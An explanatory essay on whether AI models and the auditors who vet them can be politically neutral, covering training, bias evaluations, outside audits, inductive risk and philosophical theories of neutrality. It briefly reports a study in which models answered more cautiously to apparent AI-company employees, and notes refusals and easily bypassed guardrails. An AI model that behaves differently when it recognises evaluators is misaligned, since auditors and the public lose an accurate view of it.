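# Can an AI Model, or the Auditor Who Vets It, Be Politically Neutral?

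## What is AI vetting, and what in it could be neutral?

AI vetting means examining an AI model against a standard, where the result affects whether or how people release, buy or use it. The standard may be a law, a company's written policy or a scoring sheet. Developers vet their own models before release, government agencies vet the models they buy, and auditors (people or bodies other than the developer's own product team) examine models and report on them. Much of this work concerns dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some of it examines whether a model favours one political camp over another when users ask about abortion, taxes or policing.

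The question is pressing in late 2026, when more than a billion people use these models. President Donald Trump has signed an executive order requiring AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", according to Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published by The Washington Post. Developers also advertise their neutrality. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, doing so as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These auditors will examine safety, not political slant, but the choice of auditor has become political. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*,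 reported that critics accuse some candidates of close ties to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk.

### How a model comes to its answer

The AI models discussed here are large language models, which are programs that continue a piece of text. A model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set by a process called training.

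Three researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth asked 24 models about thirty topics, including defunding the police, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. A user might ask a model whether a city should shift part of its police budget to social services. This question is a good test case for neutrality because two people can agree about crime rates and spending and still disagree about what a city owes its residents.

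Pretraining begins to shape a model's answers long before a user types anything. The developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. If that text holds many articles in favour of cutting police budgets and few against, the model will tend to produce the arguments for cutting more readily. Companies choose their data, as Schaul notes, and a rule that removes abusive posts or gives extra weight to reference works also changes which political writing the model learns from.

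A pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on much less material, trains it to answer. In a common form of fine-tuning, developers hire people to compare pairs of replies, such as two replies to the police question, and mark the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which reply raters would prefer. They then adjust the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

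This step can magnify a small majority. Suppose raters prefer reply A, which favours moving the money, to reply B, which opposes it, 60 percent of the time, and the model initially gives each reply equally often. In the usual formula, the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Training then multiplies the model's odds of giving A by e^(0.4/β), where β is the weight of a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the trained model should in theory give reply A about 98 percent of the time. The company decided which raters to hire, what guidance to give them and how large to make β, and it may have made all three decisions without considering politics.

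It can also make them with politics in mind. A 2025 report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites studies in which fairly cheap fine-tuning on politically skewed text moved a model to the left, the centre or the right. The researcher David Rozado has compared ordinary chatbots with two such experimental models, Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT.

Developers also write down principles and train the model towards them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits that the company rewards Claude for showing. One is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to give information and perspectives, but not personal opinions, on controversial subjects such as abortion rights, gun control and immigration. Police budgets are not among the examples, so the principle leaves open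 whether they belong with abortion, where Claude should hold back, or with ordinary questions of municipal finance, where it might recommend something.

Then the user types the question, and its wording can lean left or right. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a paper on training models towards written principles, includes a guide for labelling phrases as left, right or neutral. It labels "affirmative action" neutral because the phrase names the issue, "racial equity" left and "colorblind policy" right. By the same rule, "police funding" would be neutral and the slogan "defund the police" would count as left. A model that adopts the user's framing will give different answers to two users who may think they are asking the same question.

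The model receives a system prompt along with the question. This is a block of instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation. Anthropic uses its system prompt to instruct Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, though it acknowledges that this method is not foolproof. Businesses that build products on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. So the model's default response, given without special instructions about viewpoint, may differ a good deal from what the same model produces in a think tank's research tool. Users can also adjust ChatGPT's tone and give it standing instructions, and its maker, OpenAI, has asked groups across the political spectrum how it performs.

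Many products also run filters, separate programs that check the question or the drafted answer and block it if it falls into a forbidden category. A guardrail is any training, instruction or filter meant to stop a model from giving certain answers. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, while the guardrails on most of the others were easy to get around. Refusing is also a decision, one that keeps the model from taking sides on a quiz but doesn't help a resident who wants to understand the police budget before a council vote.

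### How evaluators score the answer

An evaluation is a planned test that consists of a set of prompts, a rule for scoring the answers, and a person or program that applies the rule. Somebody has to choose each of these.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 prompts, made by writing five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The company took the topics from the main US party platforms and from cultural disputes. Its rule penalises five faults:

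- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the slant of the user's question;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist;
- refusing to engage without a valid reason.

An answer on police budgets that presented the case for social workers but left out emergency response times would score worse for one-sided coverage. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less measured bias. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity do not score zero, so somebody must decide how much measured bias is acceptable.

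Anthropic built its test from paired prompts, requests that are identical except for the political side they take. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of moving police money to social services, and the other for an essay against it. The company used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The test's main measure is even-handedness, which means answering both requests in a pair equally well and equally willingly. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.

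Human raters can apply a rule like this or report how an answer strikes them. The Stanford and Dartmouth researchers used the second, simpler method, asking more than 10,000 Americans to judge the political slant of the models' answers, according to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Raters saw one answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, as left-leaning. It argued for abolishing the death penalty and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. People notice such omissions without a scoring sheet, but surveys on that scale cost too much to repeat for every new model.

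For that reason, both OpenAI and Anthropic use AI graders, which are language models that judge an answer against a scoring rule. They are inexpensive and consistent. In Anthropic's checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of even-handedness verdicts, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. Agreement is limited evidence that the verdicts are right, because two models that learned from much the same text can share a mistake. Models can also interpret the same rule differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one of the two answers sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Andrew Hall, one of the three researchers behind the survey, reports that AI grades of political bias often differ from how Americans see the same text (Hall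 (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*). The choice of grader can therefore also change the result.

### What an outside audit adds

The developer could do everything described so far itself, but an outside audit is done by someone who does not make the product. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance" when a product team examines its own system, because many writers treat independence as central to an audit. Independence here means freedom from funders, people, governments or movements with a stake in the findings. An audit also has limited force of its own, because it produces information that a regulator, a buyer or the public has to act on.

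How much an auditor can find out depends on access. The minimum, black-box access, means sending prompts and reading answers. With it, an auditor could run paired prompts about police budgets and find that a model argues better for one side. To find out why, the auditor would need to see the training data, the raters' guidance or the discarded drafts of the written principles. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a new arrangement in which outside evaluators work within the company with access comparable to an employee's, follow decisions as staff make them, and question the people responsible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company has since begun to give such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models.

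Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, called the embedded arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture" in an interview for Krywko's September 2026 Scientific American article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The article also describes a study by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, in which researchers kept the tasks constant and varied who the user appeared to be. Models gave somewhat more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but an auditor whom the model can recognise may not be seeing quite what an ordinary user sees. There is also no agreed standard yet for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves.

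### The model, the standard and the auditor

People who argue about "neutral AI" may mean the model, the standard used to vet it, or the auditor, and one of these can be neutral while another is not. The model's answers can favour one political side. The standard can favour one side by demanding more of answers that help the other. The auditor can have a stake in the outcome or just prefer one result.

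Suppose a city council wants a chatbot for its residents and hires an auditor to test its answers about the police budget. Under the contract, an answer passes if it gives the best case for moving money to social services and the best case for leaving it with the police, at about equal length. The chatbot does this, and the auditor passes it. Then a local newspaper discovers that the auditor gets half its income from a police officers' association. The answers are still balanced and the rule still applies equally to both sides, but the auditor is not independent. Its report may still be accurate, and anyone with the transcripts can check.

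Suppose the council hires an auditor with no such ties but rewrites the rule so that an answer passes only if it warns that smaller police budgets raise crime. The auditor applies the rule carefully and honestly, failing the balanced chatbot and passing a rival chatbot that argues the police's case. The standard is partisan, meaning it favours one camp on a disputed matter, and a careful, honest auditor only applies it more reliably. If the council returns to the equal-length rule and keeps the independent auditor, a chatbot that gives three paragraphs to one side and a sentence to the other will fail, and this time the fault is in the model.

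People easily mix these up in real disputes. Hall calls the bias studies by OpenAI and Anthropic serious and thoughtful, but objects that each company relies on its own models to decide what counts as biased. That is mainly a complaint about who does the judging, so a better score for ChatGPT or Claude would not answer it. An outside auditor might answer it, but would still need a rule to apply, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

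## Does every vetting process carry its designers' values?

Whichever auditor the council hires will need a rule, and somebody has to write it. Some people conclude that neutral vetting is impossible. Laid out in steps, their argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can vet a model without making choices that the facts about the model do not settle.
2. Making those choices means judging what matters, and how much.
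3. So every vetting process carries the values of the people who designed it.
4. A process that carries its designers' values favours the political camp that shares them.
5. So every vetting process is partisan.

The first three steps of the argument are sound, with a qualification about whose values end up in the process. The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which is true of some standards but false as a general rule.

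### Choices a vetter cannot avoid

A vetter has to decide which harms count, what to ask the model, how to grade the answers, where to set the pass mark and what should happen to a model that fails.

A list of harms depends on values as well as facts. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a definition of risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, consequences for "something that humans value", so anyone who lists risks has decided what is worth protecting. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks what models refuse to discuss and shows that developers decide differently. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the time and its successor GPT-5 only 1.2 percent, and the subjects that each model refused most often barely overlapped. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, most often flagged a category called Chinese Sensitive Topics.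 The researchers also made a choice when they assumed that their test material needed little or no moderation, and they acknowledge that other cultures and legal systems may require something different.

The best evidence on questions and grading comes from *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). The paper examines five benchmarks, which are published evaluations that researchers reuse to compare models. All five base their categories of harm on the usage policies of major AI developers, so they might be expected to agree. The researchers gave every benchmark's prompts to 13 open models and graded each answer with all five scoring methods.

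The choice of questions affected how much the scoring methods disagreed. The HarmEval benchmark used an automatic classifier to select prompts with highly toxic wording, while the StrongREJECT benchmark used prompts chosen for their specific, checkable answers. The scoring methods disagreed almost twice as much about answers to the HarmEval prompts.

Grading seems to have mattered more, although the researchers call that comparison suggestive because they had only 13 models. On one prompt set, 97 percent of answers failed under a scoring method that counts almost any answer as unsafe, while 12 percent of the same answers failed under a method based on specific harmful details. The first method is so strict that it barely separates the models, and the researchers left it out of several comparisons. Under the other methods, failure rates on those prompts still ranged from 12 to 45 percent.

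An auditor must also choose a pass mark. One of the five benchmarks grades answers from 1 to 5, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell counted 4 and above as unsafe. An auditor who counted 3 as unsafe too would fail at least as many answers, and nothing in the answers themselves makes either threshold correct. This is why *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls such tests normative. They assess a model's potential to cause harm, while an ordinary benchmark measures how well a model performs a task.

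The remedy affects all of this. A developer whose model fails might delay its release, retrain it, add a filter or attach a warning to some answers. A warning harms a wrongly flagged user much less than a block does, so someone who plans only to warn people can tolerate more false alarms. The harm can also fall on particular groups. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines how models treat slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, and points out that how such cases are handled determines whose speech gets suppressed.

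A defender of neutral measurement can accept all this and reply that these choices come before the measuring. Once a buyer has fixed the harms, the questions and the scoring rule, the auditor just finds out how the model does. Philosophers of science used to make much the same reply when critics pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study. They said the choice comes before science and isn't part of its method. The American philosopher Richard Rudner thought this reply had some force against the critics' existing arguments, and offered a better argument for their side.

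### The cost of being wrong

Rudner (1953) observed in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist should be very sure before declaring that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, while a factory inspector can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Both might use the same statistics, but they need different levels of confidence for an ethical reason.

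The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this chance of error inductive risk. Douglas (2000) developed the idea in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, using studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A false positive makes the chemical look more dangerous than it is and leads to needless regulation, which industry pays for, while a false negative leaves the public exposed. With a given test, a researcher can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A bigger study would reduce both, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

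Institutions often make this trade-off. *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes a later passage by Douglas about emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible. Courts tend to make the opposite choice, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

The same trade comes up in AI vetting whenever somebody chooses a filter. Suppose 10,000 messages pass through a chatbot and 100 of them are harmful. An auditor tests two filters:

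| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages blocked | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 300 | 50 |

The strict filter misses 30 fewer harmful messages than the lenient one but blocks 250 more harmless ones. It is better only if missing a harmful message is more than about 8.3 times (250/30) as bad as blocking a harmless one. Two people can agree about every number in the table and still have reason to choose different filters, because someone who thinks a missed message is ten times as bad should choose the strict filter, while someone who thinks it is five times as bad should choose the lenient one.

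A bigger test would make those numbers more precise, but it would not show how many blocked jokes or history questions are worth one missed threat. People who try to avoid that value judgment by choosing the more accurate filter still make it, perhaps without noticing, because accuracy counts every mistake equally, which amounts to setting m equal to b. By that measure, the lenient filter scores 99.1 percent with 90 mistakes, and the strict one scores 96.9 percent with 310. Having no filter at all scores 99.0 percent, because it makes only 100 mistakes.

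General conclusions about what AI can do have similar stakes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's argument to a contest in which models predicted people's life outcomes rather badly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may pass up useful policies. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may trust algorithms too much and misdirect public money.

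### Reporting the numbers and leaving the decision to others

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, published the best-known reply to Rudner three years later. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample make it probable that the batch contains no active virus. A physician wants to inoculate children with it and a veterinarian wants to inoculate pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe will fail one of them. Applying the stricter requirement to everybody doesn't help, because then the veterinarian throws away vaccine that was good enough. The scientist should report the same probability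 to both and let each decide.

An auditor could do this with the filters by reporting only the figures in the table. A primary school might well choose the strict filter, and a newsroom that monitors extremist forums might choose the lenient one. Neither has to assign an absolute value to harm. As Jeffrey noted, a choice between two actions often requires only the ratio between certain differences in value, so a single number, 8.3, is enough to choose between the filters.

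Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95 percent. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that sort either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his picture looks little like real science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

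A more practical reply is that value judgments affect the numbers before anyone reports them. Douglas gives the example of rat liver slides from a dioxin study that scientists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and each reading produced a different tumour count. In 1990 the seven experts could not readily agree, so they settled cases by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and one who calls them all malignant will raise some false alarms, so the tumour rate a regulator reads already reflects a choice about which mistakes to risk. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help, but the livers of rats on higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning.

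The filter table has the same weakness, because somebody had to label the 100 harmful messages. Suppose a second panel of labellers reviews the 300 "harmless" messages that the strict filter blocked and decides that 40 of them, all nasty insults, were harmful. Suppose also that the lenient filter let all 40 through. Neither filter has changed, but the strict one now misses 70 fewer harmful messages than the lenient one and blocks 210 more harmless ones. The break-even ratio falls from 8.3 to 3, so someone who thinks a missed message is five times as bad as a wrongly blocked one should now switch to the strict filter.

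Philosophers still disagree about how much of Rudner's argument is sound. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concedes that critics were right to fault the argument but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they cannot in practice avoid value judgments. AI auditors are in much the same position, because the people who read their reports usually want to know whether they can buy or release the model, and few will work through a table of error rates.

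Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful, even if it can't be complete. An auditor can publish both kinds of error and leave the pass mark to an accountable body, such as an elected council or a regulator that answers to a legislature. Khan and Hadfield-Menell want evaluators to disclose the grading model, its instructions, the scale and the threshold, and to report how much the result changes under other reasonable scoring methods. An auditor who did this for the filters would show the break-even ratio under both panels' labels. The council would then have to say publicly how it weighs a missed threat against a blocked joke, and voters who disagreed could object. Rudner wanted something similar. He thought objectivity lay partly in being precise about which value judgments an inquiry involves, and that scientists who refused to examine those judgments would keep making them haphazardly.

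This qualifies the argument's third step. The process would still carry values, but the most consequential ones could be the council's rather than the auditor's or the developer's. If the council receives only a certificate marked "passed", it loses that possibility because it has nothing left to decide.

### Values that nobody planned

Students of technology have been familiar with much of this since Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that physical things can embody forms of power. His best-known example is a set of bridges over the parkways on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Twelve-foot buses could not pass under them, which kept many of the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on buses off the parkways. According to the biography Winner relies on, Robert Moses, who built the bridges, intended this.

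The mechanical tomato harvester is a better parallel for AI vetting, because nobody seems to have intended its effects. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which saved growers five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. The developers were trying to make harvesting cheaper, but their work also helped determine which growers stayed in business.

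Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers several methods for giving an AI system values, and each still requires somebody to make a value judgement. If the system imitates a person of good character, somebody has to pick that person. If it infers values from the behaviour of large numbers of people, somebody has to decide whether the data should include sociopaths and fanatics. Even then, what people do can't settle which values the system should have, because people may be behaving badly. If the system emerges from a process that repeatedly selects the most moral candidates, somebody has to say what makes one candidate more moral than another.

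Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argue in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that no technology used on a large scale is value neutral, which is the broadest form of the general claim. They also argue that AI can carry more values than simpler tools because it responds to its circumstances. It makes sense to ask whether an AI system is compassionate, for example, but not whether a hammer is. They count a technology as neutral only if it leaves the balance of possible outcomes unaffected, a demanding standard that vaccines and street lights also fail. The claim is convincing and supports the idea that vetting always carries values, but it gives no reason to think that AI audits lean left or right.

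### From value-laden to partisan

A standard is value-laden if it depends on a judgment about what matters. It is partisan only if it also favors one camp, as the council's rule about crime warnings did. The fourth step of the argument rests on the mistaken assumption that every value-laden standard is partisan.

A rule that models must not help anyone make biological weapons carries a value judgment, because it puts the lives such a weapon might take ahead of the convenience of the person asking. But people on the left and the right share that judgment, as do nearly all religions and moral philosophies. Gabriel borrows the term "overlapping consensus" from the philosopher John Rawls for agreement of this kind, in which people endorse one principle for different reasons. One person may think life is sacred while another wants to reduce suffering, and both want protection from physical violence.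 Gabriel thinks the task for AI is to find principles people can accept as fair despite their moral disagreements, without first establishing which morality is true. He warns that people agree less on more demanding principles. Rights not to be harmed, for example, have wide support, much more than rights to be given things.

Even the weapons rule needs a pass mark. If it is too strict, a vaccine researcher cannot get an answer about how a virus spreads, and biologists and security officials may well disagree about how strict it should be. Their disagreement would be about the same sort of ratio as in the filter example, but it need not follow party lines.

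Rules about hate speech are different because people disagree about what counts as hate speech. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) notes that definitions vary between laws, platforms and research projects. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave identical content to seven AI moderation systems and found that the systems differed systematically in what they treated as harmful, across 125 groups of people whom the speech might target. Two examples in PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* are obviously political. The seven systems gave widely different scores to a hateful sentence about "woke people", and one system scored a hateful sentence about Christians very high while another scored it much lower. A company that picks one of these systems for its price or speed also adopts that system's standard for harmful speech, which may favour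 one side of a current political argument.

The benchmark study shows a similar divide. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked whether different benchmarks rank the same models in the same order for each type of harm, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.84 for fraud and 0.80 for physical harm, but only 0.39 for a category that combined hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. These figures measure agreement between tests, not between voters, and the researchers matched categories by label, though the same label may cover different things in different benchmarks. Still, the rankings differ most on subjects where one would expect people to disagree about what counts as harm.

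Ordinary people's ratings give less support to the idea that judgments of harm are entirely political. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Raters gave higher scores to prompts involving direct dangers, such as harm to children, and disagreed most about prompts of moderate to high harm. The content of the prompts explained about 27 percent of the variation in the ratings. The raters' own traits, including political affiliation, explained about 2 percent, or 7 percent once the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Liberals tended to give lower harm ratings than conservatives, contrary to what the usual complaint about left-wing guardrails would suggest. The researchers deliberately chose prompts ranging from harmless to appalling, so content was bound to matter most, and a test using only political prompts might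 produce quite different results.

Misinformation is the hardest case, because a rule against it can affect one side more without targeting that side. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. They found that Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely as Biden supporters to be suspended, and also shared many more links to untrustworthy news sites. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that this depends on who defines misinformation. The researchers had partly addressed this by using ratings from politically balanced groups and from panels made up only of Republicans, and the difference in sharing appeared with both. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*,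 found the same pattern on X's Community Notes, where agreement among users determines what counts as misleading.

These studies show that a politically neutral rule could have produced the unequal suspensions, but not that Twitter's rule was neutral or that its staff applied it evenly. Unequal results and designers who all vote the same way are both reasons to investigate, but neither is enough to establish whether a standard favours one side.

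Auditors can test the filter for this directly. Suppose the 9,900 harmless messages come equally from the left and the right. If 150 of the strict filter's 300 wrongly blocked messages come from each camp, it treats their harmless speech alike. If 240 come from the right and 60 from the left, it is skewed. Either result is possible whether the filter's builders all belong to one party or have no interest in politics. For the 100 harmful messages, the test should compare the percentage blocked from each camp, since one camp may send more of them. If one camp sent 80 and the filter catches 90 percent of each camp's, it will block 72 from one side and 18 from the other while applying the same rule to both.

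A standard can also become partisan if it weighs the two kinds of error differently depending on the speaker's politics. Suppose an auditor treats missing a harmful message as ten times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one when the speaker is conservative, but only twice as bad when the speaker is liberal. By the arithmetic above, the filter will be stricter for conservatives. Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence people should demand, given the consequences of a mistake, but not to replace evidence, because wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it. An auditor may therefore demand strong proof before failing any model, but demanding less when the model's answers help the party the auditor opposes is bias, even if the auditor describes it as weighing the consequences of error.

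All these checks depend on labels. The two camps can probably agree on most labels for fraud or weapons, but often can't for hate speech. A filter might block equal shares of each side's "harmless" messages only because the labellers had already counted one side's ordinary opinions as harmful. To rule that out, an auditor would have to recruit labellers from both camps and publish the messages they disagreed on.

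## Is political neutrality a coherent goal?

Recruiting labellers from both camps is worthwhile only if neutrality between them is possible. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI model can be fully neutral, by which they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Several of their arguments come from an older philosophical debate over whether a government should be neutral between its citizens' ways of life.

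### Aim, justification and effect

Liberals generally agree that a government should not favour one religion over another. Some political theorists extend this idea to every dispute about what makes a life good, as Arneson (2003) describes in *Liberal neutrality on the good*. These theorists do not all mean the same thing by neutrality. Gaus complains in *Liberal Neutrality* that most political philosophers seem to know whether they are for or against neutrality, despite considerable confusion about what it is.

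One of the main meanings of political neutrality is neutrality of aim, which means not intending to favour any side. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls described a version in which the state should do nothing intended to promote one "comprehensive doctrine", his term for a person's general view of life and of right and wrong. A government that closes shops on Sundays to get more people into church violates this, but one that closes them so that workers have a day off together does not.

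A government satisfies neutrality of justification if its basic reason for a law is not a judgment that one way of life is better than another. Suppose ministers pass a law to increase church attendance only because they think churchgoers commit fewer crimes. They aim to promote a religion but take no view on whether it is true or good, so the law is neutral in justification but not in aim.

Neutrality of effect means helping or hurting no side more than another in practice. Even the law about a shared day off isn't neutral in this sense, because a Jewish shopkeeper who already closes on Saturdays loses a second day's trade, while a Christian competitor who never opened on Sundays loses nothing.

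In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) thinks the tests of aim and justification are too permissive. A state would pass both if it gave the majority's church official status just to make the government look more legitimate. Neutrality of effect is so strict that hardly any policy passes, since even basic liberties make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their followers.

Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival ways of life equally. Suppose a town lets any group book its playing field. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to make up a game. The rule gives both groups the same rights, so it treats them neutrally, although only the softball players benefit. Conversely, a town that taxed one group's equipment at 15 percent and the other's at 25 percent would treat them unequally even if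 nobody gave up either sport. Anthropic's measure of even-handedness is close to this idea because it compares the help each side gets, regardless of what the developer intended or how voters react.

These concepts apply to AI better than the duty of neutrality does. Rawls wanted the state to be neutral between ways of life, but not between theories of justice, and his own theory takes sides on rights and on the distribution of income. Many disputes between political parties are about justice in this sense. A government also has to set some tax rate, while a chatbot can explain the case for several. *Neutrality, Political* observes that the kind of neutrality to ask of the state depends on why people want it to be neutral, and the same is true of AI. Equal treatment seems enough if the goal is to let voters make up their own minds, but effects also matter if the goal is to keep AI from changing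 who wins elections.

### The perfectionist objection

Some philosophers, known as perfectionists, think the state should not be neutral about what makes a life good, even if it can be. The most influential recent perfectionist is Joseph Raz (*The Morality of Freedom*, 1986). Wall's *The legacy of Joseph Raz* presents him as a liberal who nonetheless thought governments should promote good lives. Raz feared that strict neutrality would endanger much that people cherish in their culture, because valuable ways of life need political support. He also thought some ways of life were so worthless or demeaning that governments should curtail them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

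Defenders of neutrality usually reply by appealing to respect. Reasonable people disagree about how to live, and their answers are often so much a part of who they are that a government that disparages those answers treats them as lesser citizens. Perfectionists think this confuses respecting people with respecting their opinions. A government can respect citizens' ability to reason by giving them its reasons and letting them argue back. Similarly, Arneson argues in *Political Neutrality*, a 2014 collection edited by Roberto Merrill and Daniel Weinstock, that deferring to his mistakes when they are leading him badly astray does not show him respect.

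Wall has proposed a compromise that suits AI rather well. The state may prefer good ways of life to bad ones, but it should be neutral between ideals that have followers in the society and that reason cannot rank. By analogy, a chatbot could tell a father that he shouldn't gamble away his children's school money, and partisans on either side probably wouldn't object. It would stay neutral on whether a city should value quicker police responses above more social workers, provided that reason can't settle the question. Committed partisans on both sides will say that reason can settle it and that the answer is obvious, so a developer that sides with either needs a better ground than its own confidence.

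Fisher and colleagues add practical reasons for doubting that neutrality is desirable. People tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views, and companies have free speech rights. These are reasons to let opinionated models exist, but they don't show that a model advertised as neutral, or one that a city buys for all its residents, may take sides.

### Arguments that neutrality is impossible

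Fisher and colleagues first argue that neutrality affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility, and so already takes a side. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, develops the same idea and concludes that neutral politics cannot be justified on neutral grounds. For example, a theocrat who wants the state to enforce the true faith has no reason, given his own beliefs, to accept a state that enforces no faith.

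This seems correct, but it matters less than it appears to. Patten points out that people often have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which is also staying out. Its reason favours Sweden, but it is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. Similarly, a developer can treat Democrats and Republicans equally because it values tolerance. Fisher and colleagues concede something similar when they say neutrality of justification may be possible for those who accept that it rests on such values. The argument does rule out neutrality towards everyone, including people who reject tolerance, and somebody has to decide who those people are.

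A second argument, from Fisher and colleagues, is that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are a political position like any other. Iwasa uses an example to show why splitting the difference fails. Suppose citizen A wants the state to supply −4 units of something and citizen B wants 6. The state can supply 1, which is 5 units from what each of them wants. If citizen C then arrives and wants 1, supplying 1 favours C, and no other number is equally far from all three. Supplying 1,000 units would be closer to equal treatment in proportion, since it is 1,004, 994 and 999 units from what A, B and C want, but none of them wants that. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every political question treats everyone alike but helps no one.

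A chatbot that recommends trimming the police budget by 5 percent is not neutral. It has sided with moderates against people who want to halve the budget and people who want to raise it. But Iwasa's difficulty arises because the state must choose one number for everybody. A chatbot can write each user a speech for that user's own position, just as the chair of a debate can give each speaker five minutes without taking a position between them. The argument therefore refutes the idea that neutral means centrist, but not the idea that neutrality means treating all sides by the same rule. Applying such a rule still requires deciding how many sides to include.

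Fisher and colleagues argue that a model also cannot become neutral by staying silent, because inaction favours the stronger side. Iwasa retells an example that Raz took from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children each ask their father to back them in a dispute. The older and stronger child will win whether the father refuses or helps both equally. Raz concluded that the father can be neutral and unfair at once.

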